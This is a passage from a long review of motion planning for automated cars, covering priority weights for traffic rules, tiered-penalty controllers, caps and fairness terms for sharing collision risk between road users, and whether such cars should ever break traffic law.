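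The team calculated valid weights for moments from recorded drives in nuPlan, a driving simulator and data set. The planner enforces 13 of the 25 rules in their rulebook, in three levels: safety, law and comfort. In 11 of 14 kinds of scenario, they found valid weights for the first moment they examined. The weights were nearly equal in nine of the 11, with ratios of 1:1:1 or about 2:1:1. The other two had ratios of 168:1:1 and 1,503:1:1.

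The usual approach had given the team weights of 1,000, 100 and 10. In a separate check, they found two kinds of scenario where the comfort weight of 10 was too low and had to be at least about 89. The method picks a point near the middle of the valid range, so the near-equal ratios don't mean that levels need equal weights. In three of the nine cases, it picked the exact middle of the search range, which ran from 1 to 100 million for each weight, and a wide range of other weights would also have worked.

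### How long valid weights last

Weights soon stop being valid as the car moves. The team sampled each drive every 2.5 seconds and looked for weights that would work at several samples in a row. A set of weights typically covered only one interval, and no set worked throughout any of the 14 kinds of scenario.

They then examined one drive behind a slow vehicle at every planning step, 0.1 seconds apart. They found valid weights at 83 of 144 steps. Of the 82 sets of weights they could test at the next step, only nine were still valid, and none lasted longer than 0.3 seconds. The set of limits restricting the trajectory changed between almost every pair of consecutive steps. This probably explains why the weights stopped being valid, since each change alters what they have to outweigh. In the two kinds of scenario where the set of limits stayed the same, the weights remained valid at every sample.

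A planner could switch to the full top-down method whenever its weights stop being valid, but checking this exactly means solving the ranked problem first. Hajieghrary and colleagues tried a check that needs less computation, which compares the levels that the car currently satisfies with those it satisfied when they calculated the weights. It detected 55 per cent of the cases in which the weights had stopped being valid, including all 16 during lane changes to the left but none of the 16 behind a slow vehicle.

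| Planner | Median time per step |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum with calculated weights | 1.14 s |
| Weighted sum, with the top-down method as a fallback | 6.10 s |
| Top-down method at every step | 10.85 s |

All three research prototypes are far too slow for a car that replans every 0.1 seconds. The planner with the fallback used the top-down method at 35 per cent of steps, above the 20 per cent ceiling the team had set in advance.

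With the calculated weights, the car broke traffic rules in more of the same places as it did under the top-down method. Of the episodes in which it broke a rule, 46 per cent matched one under the top-down method, compared with 23 per cent with the conventional weights. But when the team compared the resulting drives by the ranking itself, the calculated weights did better in five kinds of scenario, worse in four and equally well in two, which does not show that they produce better driving.

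Driving also violates the convexity assumption, because blending a path to the left of an obstacle with one to the right produces a path that hits it. The planner handles this by replacing the equations of the car's motion with a linear approximation around the latest plan. The guarantee applies to this simplified problem, which may exclude a better trajectory on the other side of the obstacle.

### A controller with four penalty tiers

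In July, a month before the paper on weights, the same group published a controller that uses squared penalties. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) sorts nine families of rules into four tiers. The controller plans three seconds ahead and replans every 0.1 seconds.

| Tier | Rules | Weight on squared slack |
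|---|---|---|
| Safety | collisions, road boundary | 100,000,000 |
| Regulation | speed limit, traffic lights, route | 100,000 |
| Comfort | braking, jerk, sideways acceleration | 100 |
| Efficiency | following distance | 1 |

Only the limits on acceleration, steering and the car's top speed are hard constraints. Collision avoidance is a soft constraint, so the planner can trade it against other goals. For example, exceeding the speed limit by 10 metres per second for one step adds a penalty of 100,000 × 10², or 10 million. The collision penalty depends on how far the squared distance to another road user falls below 3², or 9. A shortfall of 0.32, which means coming about 5 centimetres inside the 3-metre buffer, also adds about 10 million. The planner would therefore let the car get slightly closer to another road user to avoid a large speeding violation. That trade may be sensible, but a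 strict ranking would forbid it.

To keep the problem small, all the rules in a tier share one slack variable at each step, so only the largest violation counts. If the car already exceeds the collision limit by one square metre, it can also exceed the road-boundary limit by up to one metre without adding to the penalty. The team acknowledges that the units don't match and suggests dividing each violation by its own threshold.

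Hajieghrary and colleagues knew that a linear penalty could enforce a limit exactly, but they chose squared penalties because these are easier to optimise. A squared penalty's slope changes gradually as the car crosses a limit, whereas a linear penalty's slope jumps. With a linear penalty near the threshold weight, some of the solver's internal quantities may also lack unique values. The team reports that squared penalties made the solver markedly more reliable over 28,131 planning problems. They left a linear version for later work.

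The August paper compares linear and squared penalties in simulation, using its own planner. Switching from linear to squared penalties significantly increased violations of the comfort rules, but the team could not detect a difference in safety. The theoretical weakness of squared penalties therefore had a limited practical effect in these tests, though serious safety violations were too rare to establish whether it affects safety.

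### How the controller drove

The team tested the July controller in 150 simulated scenarios built from Waymo's public traffic recordings and chosen mainly for their complexity. Half of the planning problems took less than about 28 milliseconds on a workstation, but the slowest took 5.74 seconds. With a time limit of 90 milliseconds, the slowest took 104 milliseconds, because the solver checks the time only between iterations. About 12 per cent of problems reached the limit, and for those the solver returned the best plan it had found.

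An unfinished plan can describe motion that the car cannot perform. In one case, the planned position for the next step was 15.5 metres from where the steering and acceleration commands would have taken the car. The team therefore applies the commands to its vehicle model and uses the resulting position. When the solver fails altogether, the car brakes gently.

For comparison, the team replayed what the human driver had done in each recording. On 16 safety and traffic rules, the controller complied 93.6 per cent of the time on average and the human driver 93.7 per cent. Several individual rules fared worse:

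| Rule | Human replay | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| Stay off surfaces not meant for driving | 99.98% | 97.12% |
| Stay on the drivable surface | 100% | 97.94% |
| Obey the speed limit | 99.50% | 97.25% |
| Keep out of bike lanes | 99.04% | 98.08% |
| Limit jerk | 96.31% | 92.57% |

The first two belong to the controller's top tier, so even a weight of 100 million did not keep the car on the road as reliably as the human drivers did. The weight may not be the only cause, because the controller uses simplified versions of the rules the team judges it by. The losses on the first three rules in the table occurred only in the half of the scenarios where the car strayed furthest from the human's path.

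Gains on other rules, such as keeping a safe following distance, offset these losses in the average. Some of those gains may arise because a replayed driver cannot react when the simulated traffic behaves differently from the recording. The controller also used the recorded path as a guide, which a car on the road would not have. On a random sample of 50 scenarios, it complied one percentage point less often than the human drivers on average.

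The spacing between the tiers mattered for this controller. When the team gave every tier a weight of 10,000, the average deficit on the 16 rules grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. Raising all four weights to 100 million increased it to 1.03 points. This is consistent with the near-equal weights in the August paper because the penalties have different shapes. Squared penalties lead to a compromise between conflicting rules that depends on the ratio of their weights. With linear penalties, a controller can give up a rule completely if its weight is slightly below a threshold, but satisfies it exactly if the weight is slightly above.

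### Writing a ranking as one score

In general, no formula can score every trajectory and always order them as the ranking does. *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi et al., 2024) cites a 1954 result by the economist Gérard Debreu that rules out such a formula even for two rules, if their violations can take any value. Each possible violation of the higher-ranked rule would need its own stretch of the number line to hold all the violations of the lower-ranked one, and the line does not have room for that many separate stretches.

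In a weighted sum, no finite weight reproduces the rules' priority order for every pair of trajectories. In the earlier example of trivial gains, a trajectory with violations of 3.005 on the higher rule and 100 on the lower ranks above one with 3.006 and 2. To reproduce that order, the higher rule's weight must be more than 98,000 times the lower one's. If the difference on the higher rule were ten times smaller, it would have to be more than 980,000 times. An exact penalty can still succeed because the planner only needs the right trajectory to come first. Halder and colleagues note that equivalent weights are available only in special cases, such as linear or convex problems, or rules that a trajectory either satisfies or breaks.

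Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, use the last of these cases. They rank a trajectory by which rules it satisfies, so N rules produce only 2ᴺ ranks. A trajectory gets a fixed number of points for each rule it satisfies, and each rule is worth 2.01 times as many points as the one below it. With three rules, the points are 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01, so the top rule is worth more than the other two together (6.05). A small extra term, which can never outweigh a difference in rank, rewards satisfying rules by a wider margin and breaking them by less.

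The solver needs a score that changes smoothly, so the team replaces each jump in points with a steep curve. The score then only approximates the ranking near the point where a trajectory starts to break a rule. It also has many local peaks, so the planner first scores 7,776 rough trajectories, made from combinations of braking or accelerating and steering left, right or straight ahead, and then refines the best one. This takes two optimisations, whereas checking every combination of six rules could take 64.

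In simulation, the planner produced 7 to 10 plans a second and changed its behaviour without retuning. When a stopped vehicle blocked the lane and the car was going too fast to stop, it moved into the left lane if there was a gap and onto the shoulder otherwise. At a lower speed it stopped, because the rules against crossing lane lines ranked above the minimum-speed rule. The planner was given the exact future paths of the other vehicles, which a real planner has to predict, and it was not guaranteed to find the best trajectory.

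In Halder and colleagues' planner, violation levels record roughly how badly a trajectory breaks each rule, but the levels for all the rules have to fit into one number. If twelve rules shared a 64-bit integer equally, each would have five bits, enough for 32 levels.

Penlington and colleagues treat violations as continuous quantities and start the search with similar weights, then gradually reduce those of the lower rules. If the top rule's weight were enormous from the start, the solver would nearly ignore the lower rules and might settle on a poor trajectory. If the reduction continued forever, the weighted sum would order any two trajectories as the ranking does. They prove that the search approaches points where small changes no longer reduce the violation of the top rule, although such a point may not be the best one.

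On a test problem with two rules, the team ran the search from 10,000 starting points. It found the best solution from all of them when the weights changed slowly, but from only 2.5 per cent when they changed quickly. The driving experiments changed the weights slowly, over 480 steps per plan. By the last step, each of the five rules had only about 2.2 times the weight of the next rule down, so the planner could still trade a higher rule against a lower one.

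On 150 scenarios from Waymo's recordings, the new method tied with the top-down method in 117 of them and had lower average violations on all five rules. The top-down method's averages were worse mainly because of a few failures, including two in which the car left the road and stopped.

The team also constructed 15 versions of a scene in which a vehicle cuts in and brakes to join a traffic jam. The top-down planner stayed behind that vehicle every time. The new planner changed lanes in 14 versions and did better by the ranking in 13. In one of the remaining two, it briefly exceeded the speed limit, and in the other, the vehicle cutting in pushed the car onto the shoulder. Averaged over all 15 versions, the new planner violated the top-ranked rule, which covers collisions, more than the top-down planner did.

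## How should risk to different people be limited and shared?

A planner can lower the total risk and still distribute it unfairly. If it passes close to a cyclist to leave more room beside a lorry, the car's passengers become safer and the cyclist less safe. A formula that measures collision risk as a single quantity does not include who bears it.

Sharing risk fairly between road users requires both a weighted cost and a limit on each person's risk. Many manoeuvres make one person safer but put another at greater risk, so a planner that could never raise anyone's risk would hardly be able to move. It has to weigh one person's risk against another's. But a weighted sum can leave one person in great danger if enough other people gain a little, so the planner also needs the limit. *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* (Goodall, 2014) cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's observation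 that radiation exposure guidelines also combine optimisation with a dose limit for each individual.

### How a self-protective car endangers others

Whenever a car moves sideways in its lane, it shifts risk between nearby road users. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) describes a Google patent for a car that could move away from a truck on one side even if this brought it closer to a small car on the other. Under the patent, the car could also leave more room for vulnerable road users.

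Crash physics explains Gerdes and Thornton's point that a car designed mainly to protect its occupants might place little weight on pedestrians. How badly a crash hurts people depends largely on how abruptly their speed changes. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, calculate this change for road user A in a collision with road user B as

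Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. The square root is the speed at which the two approach each other, and the lighter party undergoes most of the change. For example, suppose a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 14 metres per second (50 km/h) hits something stationary:

| What the car hits | Change in the car's speed | Change in the other party's speed |
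|---|---|---|
| Cyclist and bicycle, 90 kg | 0.8 m/s | 13.2 m/s |
| Another car, 1,500 kg | 7.0 m/s | 7.0 m/s |
| Lorry, 15,000 kg | 12.7 m/s | 1.3 m/s |

A planner that minimises harm to the car's own passengers therefore has a strong reason to keep away from lorries but almost none to keep away from cyclists.

The same planner can also harm someone by moving its car out of the way. In Goodall's example, an automated car has stopped in front of a pedestrian crossing, and a distracted driver approaches from behind at 30 miles per hour. The automated car pulls into the next lane to avoid a collision, and the distracted driver may then hit the pedestrian. If the automated car had stayed where it was, it would have absorbed much of the impact, and its passenger would have had the protection of a modern car.

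As Goodall points out, a planner that minimises total harm would stay put even if the impact paralysed the passenger, because it would rate the pedestrian's death as worse. Most people would find that unacceptable too. They might expect a passenger to accept a small risk for a stranger's sake, but not an unlimited one.

### Estimating the risk to each person

Geisslinger and colleagues developed their planner at the Technical University of Munich and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. It repeats four steps:

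1. It samples many possible trajectories and estimates the risk that each one would impose on every road user.
2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity, partly by whether they exceed a cap on risk.
3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the highest level that contains any.
4. It selects the trajectory with the lowest cost, carries out one time step and plans again.

Risk here is the probability of a collision, p, multiplied by the harm expected from it, H. To estimate p, a neural network predicts where each road user is most likely to go and how far they might stray from that path. The planner then calculates the chance that that road user's shape will overlap with the car's.

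Harm runs from 0, for a collision that hurts nobody, to 1. The planner calculates it as

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × Δv − c_area))

where c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. The curve is S-shaped, so harm rises slowly at low speeds, then steeply, then levels off near 1. The team fitted the coefficients to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for vulnerable road users. They used the probability of at least a serious injury as the measure of harm, so a risk of 0.001 means roughly a 1-in-1,000 chance of one.

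A collision with the same person could happen at several moments along a trajectory. These possibilities are not independent, so the planner uses the highest value of p × H instead of adding the values up. For example, a collision after one second with a probability of 0.002 and a harm of 0.5 has a risk of 0.001. If a collision half a second later has a probability of 0.004 and a harm of 0.4, its risk is 0.0016, and the planner records 0.0016.

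The estimates cover only uncertainty about where other people will go. They leave out errors in detecting and locating people and in controlling the car. A person the sensors miss has no recorded risk, so neither the cap nor the cost can protect them.

### A cap on risk

The cap, which Geisslinger and colleagues call the maximum acceptable risk, determines which trajectories the planner may normally use. In their example, a car comes up behind a cyclist on a road with oncoming traffic. Only overtaking would exceed the cap, so the car stays behind, however much time overtaking would save.

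When the cap limits the car's own risk, the planner combines the risks from everyone the car might hit:

1 − (1 − R₁) × (1 − R₂) × …

Risks of 0.002 and 0.003 combine to just under 0.005. The planner does not combine risks this way for other road users, because it has less information about the dangers they face from one another.

If every trajectory exceeds the cap, the planner accepts one at a lower level of validity, so the problem never becomes infeasible. As long as a valid trajectory exists, the planner minimises the sum of costs for risk, comfort and mobility. When none exists, it minimises only the cost for risk.

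The cap resembles the thresholds in Wongpiromsarn's risk-aware rulebooks, but the two methods differ when no trajectory meets the limit. Wongpiromsarn's method minimizes the excess over the threshold, whereas the Munich planner returns to its weighted cost. In Goodall's example, staying put might exceed the cap for the passenger, and moving might exceed it for the pedestrian. If both did, the Munich planner would use its weights to choose which of them to endanger.

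Geisslinger and colleagues do not propose a value for the cap. They note that authorities already set such limits implicitly through speed limits and rules on following distance. Today's level of safety with human drivers gives a first indication of where to set the cap, though they expect the public to demand much more of automated cars. A companion paper, *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023), made a first attempt to set a value by comparing self-driving cars with other means of transport. It weighs risks against benefits, as regulators do when they approve medicines. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, lower caps reduced risk, but a cap on single manoeuvres does not limit the risk a person accumulates over many of them.

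### Four principles in one cost

Among trajectories at the same level of validity, four principles determine the cost of risk:

J_Risk = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

Geisslinger and colleagues call minimizing total risk the Bayes principle. Its term, J_B, is the average risk over all road users. Dividing by the number of road users keeps J_B on the same scale in quiet and crowded scenes.

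**Equality.** J_E is the average difference in risk across all pairs of road users. It is zero when everyone bears the same risk.

**Care for the worst-off.** J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, raised to a power γ of at least 1. It ignores probability. If one trajectory has a one-in-a-million chance of a collision with a harm of 0.9, and another has a one-in-a-hundred chance of a collision with a harm of 0.8, J_M penalises the first more, although the second's risk is nearly 9,000 times as high.

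Raising harm to the power γ keeps this term from dominating the others. With γ at 1, harms of 0.5 and 0.4 differ by 0.1, far more than risks typically differ. With γ at 10, the same harms become about 0.001 and 0.0001, so the difference falls to about 0.0009.

**Responsibility.** J_R reduces the weight of risks to people who are responsible for the danger. Each road user i has a degree of responsibility rᵢ, from 0 up to but not including 1, and

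J_R = (r₁ × R₁ + … + r_n × R_n) / n

J_R has the same weight as J_B and the opposite sign, so each person's risk is multiplied by 1 − rᵢ in the average. The 2022 preprint contains two apparent slips. Its formula for J_Risk ends with J_B, although the text describes J_R, and its formula for J_R omits the division by n. Without that division, in a scene with five road users, the planner could lower its cost by endangering anyone whose responsibility exceeded 0.2, which is the kind of pointless harm Geisslinger and colleagues intended to rule out.

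Other researchers have adopted parts of the formula. For instance, *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses its terms for total risk, equality and the worst-off in a planner that learns by trial and error.

### Choosing between two plans

An example shows how the terms and the cap interact. Plan A puts a risk of 0.001 on the car's occupant and 0.004 on a cyclist. Plan B puts a risk of 0.003 on each. The greatest possible harm is the same in both plans. These risks are far higher than in ordinary driving, to keep the arithmetic short.

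| Plan | Occupant | Cyclist | Average risk | Difference | Sum at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.003 | 0.0055 |
| B | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.0030 | 0 | 0.0030 |

A planner that protects only its occupant chooses plan A. A planner that minimises average risk also chooses plan A, because it lowers the occupant's risk by more than it raises the cyclist's. Adding the equality term reverses this choice if its weight is more than a sixth of the weight on average risk.

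A cap of 0.0035 rules out plan A whatever the weights are, because the cyclist's risk is too high. A cap of 0.0045 permits both plans and a cap of 0.0025 permits neither, so in both cases the choice depends on the weights.

The equality term can also favor a plan that makes someone worse off and benefits no one. Suppose plan C puts a risk of 0.004 on both people. The cyclist is no safer than under plan A, and the occupant's risk is four times as high. With equal weights, the cost is 0.004 for plan C and 0.0055 for plan A, so the planner would choose C. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality.

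In this formula, the problem arises whenever the equality weight is more than half the weight on average risk, however many people are present. With n people present, raising the lowest person's risk by a small amount increases the average by 1/n of that amount and reduces the average difference by 2/n of it. In the example, if the equality weight were between a sixth and a half of the weight on average risk, the planner would rank plan B first, A second and C last. A cap doesn't have this side effect, because increasing someone's risk never makes a trajectory more attractive under a cap.

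Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) responded to the published algorithm in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to a later summary by Tolksdorf and colleagues, the debate was about whether some of the principles had been taken out of context and whether they could directly conflict in certain scenarios. Plans A and B show such a conflict between lowest total risk and equality.

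### The 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, the public collection that Halder and colleagues also used. Some came from recorded traffic, and researchers designed others to be dangerous. The scenarios covered cities, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China.

The team compared three versions of the planner. The ethical version gave equal weight to all the principles it used. The selfish version minimised only the car's own risk, and the standard version did not consider risk. Since most risks were close to zero under all three, the team compared the 100 highest risk values for each group of road users.

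- **The car itself** faced similar risks under the ethical and selfish versions, with a slight disadvantage under the ethical one.
- **All other road users** faced significantly lower risks under the ethical version than under the selfish one.
- **Vulnerable road users**, who are a subset of the others, benefited most. They gained more than the car lost, but they still bore higher risks than the car did, because a collision hurts them more.

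Both versions that accounted for risk, including the selfish one, were safer for every group than the standard version, which did not.

The ethical version minimises risk as estimated by the same model that produced these figures, so an improvement was likely. The harm in crashes that occurred in the simulation is a more independent check. It mostly followed the same pattern, but total harm to other road users was about the same under the ethical and selfish versions. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The evidence that the planner shifts estimated risk is therefore better than the evidence that it prevents injuries.

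The simulated road users also followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. A real driver might brake when the car moved over, and a real cyclist might swerve. For the same reason, the team left out the responsibility principle and tested only the other three. The team used equal weights only as an example and wants society to decide the weights and the cap. Other researchers can vary these choices, since TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning* provides the code and settings for all three versions. A full run takes about 48 hours with ten parallel processes.

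### Risk from other people's point of view

A manoeuvre that an automated car assesses as safe can seem dangerous to someone nearby. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an automated car that overtakes a slower vehicle through its blind spot and cuts in front. The automated car has tracked the slower vehicle throughout and can predict with confidence that they will not collide, but the other driver has only just seen the automated car and does not know what it will do next.

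Their February 2026 paper therefore gives each pair of road users two risks. One uses the car's uncertainty about the other road user and the severity of a crash for the car. The other uses an estimate of that road user's uncertainty about the car and the severity of a crash for them. The team compared three costs:

- The **egoistic** cost includes only risk from the car's point of view.
- The **altruistic** cost includes only risk from the other road users' points of view.
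- The **collective** cost is the average of the two.

An MPC planner minimised one of these costs together with terms for following its path, keeping to its speed, staying on the road and driving smoothly. The researchers ran it in 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 involving merging and 65 from recorded traffic on an American motorway. Software that predicts how other people see a car is still at an early stage, so they set other road users' uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high. They simulated each scenario seven times, with one egoistic run, three altruistic runs and three collective runs.

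Compared with the egoistic cost, the collective cost raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent, depending on the level of uncertainty. Total risk was the same or lower. These are relative changes in a weighted score, so they do not directly measure injuries avoided.

The altruistic cost, which ignored the passengers' safety, produced the highest total risk. Compared with the collective cost, it put the car in much greater danger without consistently making other people much safer. At the T-junctions, the altruistic car even came closer to its nearest neighbour on average (3.6 to 4.0 metres) than the egoistic car did (4.1 metres).

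The collective cost made the car more cautious in some situations but not in others. In one merging scenario, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict its movements, but slowed down and took a larger gap when they could not. At a T-junction, the collective car let another vehicle pass before turning left, whereas the egoistic car turned first. The effect on progress was small, with the collective car covering an average of 51.7 to 52.0 metres at the T-junctions and the egoistic car 52.3.

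The Munich planner's harm model assigns different harm to a cyclist and a car's occupant in the same crash, so Tolksdorf and colleagues are only partly right when they write that the planner takes no account of differences between road users' perspectives. The planner does not estimate how uncertain the cyclist is about the car. The collective cost, in turn, has no equality term and no cap on individual risk, so a planner using it could accept a high risk to one person if the manoeuvre lowered the total, as in plan A.

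The 2026 study shares some of the earlier one's weaknesses. Other road users again did not react to the car. The study also assigned everyone in a scene the same level of uncertainty, although a driver with the car in a blind spot knows much less than one who can see it fully.

### Would passengers accept the extra risk?

A manufacturer might hesitate to sell a car that raises its passengers' risk by 8 per cent, even if others gain more. In studies of unavoidable crashes, people approved of cars that minimise total harm but preferred to ride in ones that protect their passengers.

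Krügel and Uhl found that people were more generous when harm was possible rather than certain. They asked 1,807 people in Germany to choose one of 99 positions for an automated car between two other road users. A collision was least likely in the middle. The researchers told participants that any collision would be very unlikely but would kill everyone involved. On average, participants placed the car further from a vehicle with more people in it, even when they imagined riding in the automated car, so that this choice increased their own risk.

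The shifts were small, about two positions for each additional person in the fuller vehicle. In a follow-up with 108 participants, 92 per cent correctly identified the middle as the safest position, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the result. But participants had nothing to lose, and Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the experiment with money at stake. Their later paper, *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (2025), reports very similar preferences among almost 11,000 people in eight countries.

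Other experiments found a stronger preference for self-protection. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, found that people's choices depended strongly on whether they took the perspective of a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, people became more willing to save pedestrians as the pedestrians' risk rose. A cap on passengers' risk might therefore make sharing risk easier to accept, because buyers would know the most risk the car could normally expose them to.

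### Traits the planner may not use

Krügel and Uhl's participants considered how many people were in each vehicle. The Munich harm model omits this number, so a full minibus can count the same as a van with only a driver. The model also leaves out age, sex and quality of life. Geisslinger and colleagues refuse to decide whether death is always worse than a lifelong disability, and they exclude property damage.

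These exclusions are hard constraints on the information that enters the cost function, not on trajectories. Excluding a trait is stricter than giving it a low weight, because even a low weight on age could decide between two otherwise almost equal trajectories. A planner without information about age must treat a younger and an older pedestrian alike. Reviewers can test this by changing the age of a simulated pedestrian and checking that the car's path stays the same.

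A constraint against considering personal traits is appropriate because public opinion is a poor guide. Goodall cites a survey in which respondents assigned a lower value to the lives of older pedestrians. A car that applied those values would violate the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' code of ethics, which bans age discrimination. Geisslinger and colleagues add that leaving out personal traits fits the requirements of ethics committees and the law in many countries.

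Excluding age also makes a harm model underestimate the danger to older people, because an older pedestrian is likely to suffer worse injuries than a younger one at the same impact speed. In the Munich formula, a higher estimate would make the car keep further away from them. In a formula that counted the years of life a person could expect to lose, including age could have the opposite effect. A designer who excludes age gives up the extra protection to rule out age discrimination.

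The ban makes most sense for the harm model. Prediction software may still need to recognise children, because they move differently from adults and may run into the road without looking. Ignoring these differences would make the car less safe for children.

Traits can also enter indirectly, because the formula for Δv uses mass, which varies with age and sex. For pedestrians the effect is slight. When the 1,500-kilogram car hits someone at 14 metres per second, the change in speed is 13.5 metres per second for a person of 50 kilograms and 13.2 for one of 90. Crash records can introduce bias as well. The team made their model treat impacts on the left and right sides of a vehicle alike, because the raw data would have put front-seat passengers at a disadvantage compared with drivers.

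The model leaves out helmets, which avoids the problem Goodall describes, where a planner steers towards the better-protected motorcyclist. But it still includes vehicle mass, so a planner could steer towards a large SUV rather than a smaller sedan for the same reason.

### Should the car protect rule-breakers less?

The responsibility principle lets the planner consider what people do, although the planner may not consider who they are. Geisslinger and colleagues base a person's degree of responsibility on three things.

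One factor in a person's responsibility is whether they obey traffic rules. The planner calculates the area that each road user could physically reach without breaking those rules. If a collision is physically possible but would happen outside this area, the road user would have to break a rule to get there. Another factor is the danger that a type of vehicle brings to the road, so drivers carry a small degree of responsibility that grows with their vehicle's mass, however well they drive. The last factor is room for manoeuvre. In a rear-end collision, for example, the driver behind is responsible because they could have left a larger gap.

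Supporters of the discount argue that it is fair because someone who creates a danger has a weaker claim to have others bear it. Geisslinger and colleagues also want to discourage abuse, such as pedestrians stepping in front of automated cars because they know the cars will stop. At nuTonomy, Censi and colleagues used a strict ranking for a similar purpose, so their car would accept a faster impact to avoid being at fault. A discount is more moderate because a large enough danger to the rule-breaker can still outweigh a small danger to someone else.

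Suppose that the cyclist in plans A and B has run a red light and has a responsibility of 0.5. The discount lowers average risk from 0.0025 to 0.0015 under plan A and from 0.003 to 0.00225 under plan B. With the equality term at full weight, the planner still chooses plan B. If the equality weight is 0.2, the discount changes the choice from B to A, and the cyclist bears the higher risk. A cap of 0.0035 would prevent this, because the cap applies to risk before the discount.

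One objection is that software cannot judge blame well enough. Geisslinger and colleagues concede the philosopher Antti Kauppinen's point that responsibility can be arbitrarily complex. A pedestrian may run into the road out of carelessness or because someone is chasing them, and the two can look the same to a car's sensors. A child who chases a ball into the road breaks the rules but does not deserve less protection. Even for a careless adult, a greater chance of death is a severe penalty for an offence usually punished by a fine at most.

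The discount also does not help when the person at fault is not the one in danger. In Goodall's example, a distracted driver causes the emergency, but the planner has to choose between its own passenger and a pedestrian, neither of whom is at fault.

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the size of the discount for each offence to future research. A designer could keep it small and rely on the cap to protect people who make mistakes. But when every trajectory exceeds the cap, the planner decides by the discounted cost alone, so a wrong judgement about blame could do the most damage in an emergency.

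## Must the car always obey traffic law, and what do statutes and ethics codes fix?

Designers who discount the risk to rule-breakers must also decide how strictly their own car follows traffic law. Many traffic rules seem to suit hard constraints, such as stopping at stop signs, staying under the speed limit, and not crossing a double yellow line. Gerdes and Thornton consider adding a fourth rule, ranked below their three rules on collisions, that requires the car to obey traffic law unless doing so would cause a collision. They then question this rule because people do not drive that way.

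Human drivers roll through four-way stops, and Google's early self-driving cars had trouble at these junctions because they waited for the other cars to stop. Drivers on American highways commonly exceed the speed limit and would be surprised to get a ticket for going a few miles per hour over. In cities, they cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked vehicle. Gerdes and Thornton conclude that drivers treat traffic law as an extra cost to weigh against time, safety and the flow of traffic.

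Suppose a driver covers 20 kilometres of motorway at 110 km/h where the limit is 100. This saves 65 seconds, worth 36 cents at $20 an hour. If one such trip in a thousand ends in a $100 fine, the expected fine is 10 cents, so a driver who considers only time and money will speed.

Gerdes and Thornton suggest making collision avoidance a hard constraint and treating the rest of the traffic code as weighted costs. They expect the public to resent automated cars that slow everyone down, because today's travel times depend on the law being applied loosely. Google had already programmed its cars to exceed the speed limit where this increased safety.

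### From one driver to a fleet

How drivers treat the law does not settle how a manufacturer should treat it. Gerdes and Thornton themselves find the idea of a car programmed to bend the law "somewhat unsettling". A driver who rolls through a stop sign makes that decision for one car at one junction, whereas a designer who sets the penalty for rolling stops slightly too low makes it for every car the company runs. If 3,000 cars each pass 100 stop signs a day, that one penalty can produce 300,000 rolling stops daily.

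Automated cars also change how traffic law can be enforced. In *Ethics of automated vehicles* (2021), Reed, Leiman and colleagues note that police miss or overlook many minor breaches, whereas an automated car records its own speed and position. Every breach can therefore be identified afterwards. In the motorway example, a certain fine of $100 would far outweigh the 36 cents saved, so the same cost function would keep the car at 100 km/h. Yet speeding would be no more dangerous to other people than when a fine is unlikely. A weight based on fines reflects how well the police enforce a rule, which may have little to do with how much the rule matters.

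Strict obedience also carries risks, because other drivers don't expect it. Reed and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison by Goodall in which other vehicles struck automated cars from behind 4.8 times as often as they struck human-driven ones. Goodall thought the location and timing of the automated cars' stops at intersections had probably contributed.

### Breaking a rule for safety

Reed and colleagues examine two breaches of traffic law that might prevent harm, speeding and driving onto the pavement. They draw on a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales with 178 respondents, including manufacturers, police forces, charities and private individuals.

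Some respondents thought an automated car should never speed. They argued that any tolerance would in effect raise the limit, and that a car should not begin a manoeuvre that requires speeding. Others would allow speeding briefly, for instance to finish overtaking before an oncoming vehicle arrives, and some proposed a maximum of five or ten seconds. Nobody supported driving well above the limit or speeding because a passenger asked.

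Respondents' views on whether the car should drive on the pavement depended on the reason. Most would accept it as a last resort to avoid a collision, and a small majority would accept it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass. Only about a third would accept it to keep traffic moving. Opponents worried about pedestrians who could not get out of the way, and about the car bursting a tyre or hitting a lamp post if it struck the kerb at speed. British law already provides a defence for driving on a footpath to save life, but the car would have to detect such an emergency.

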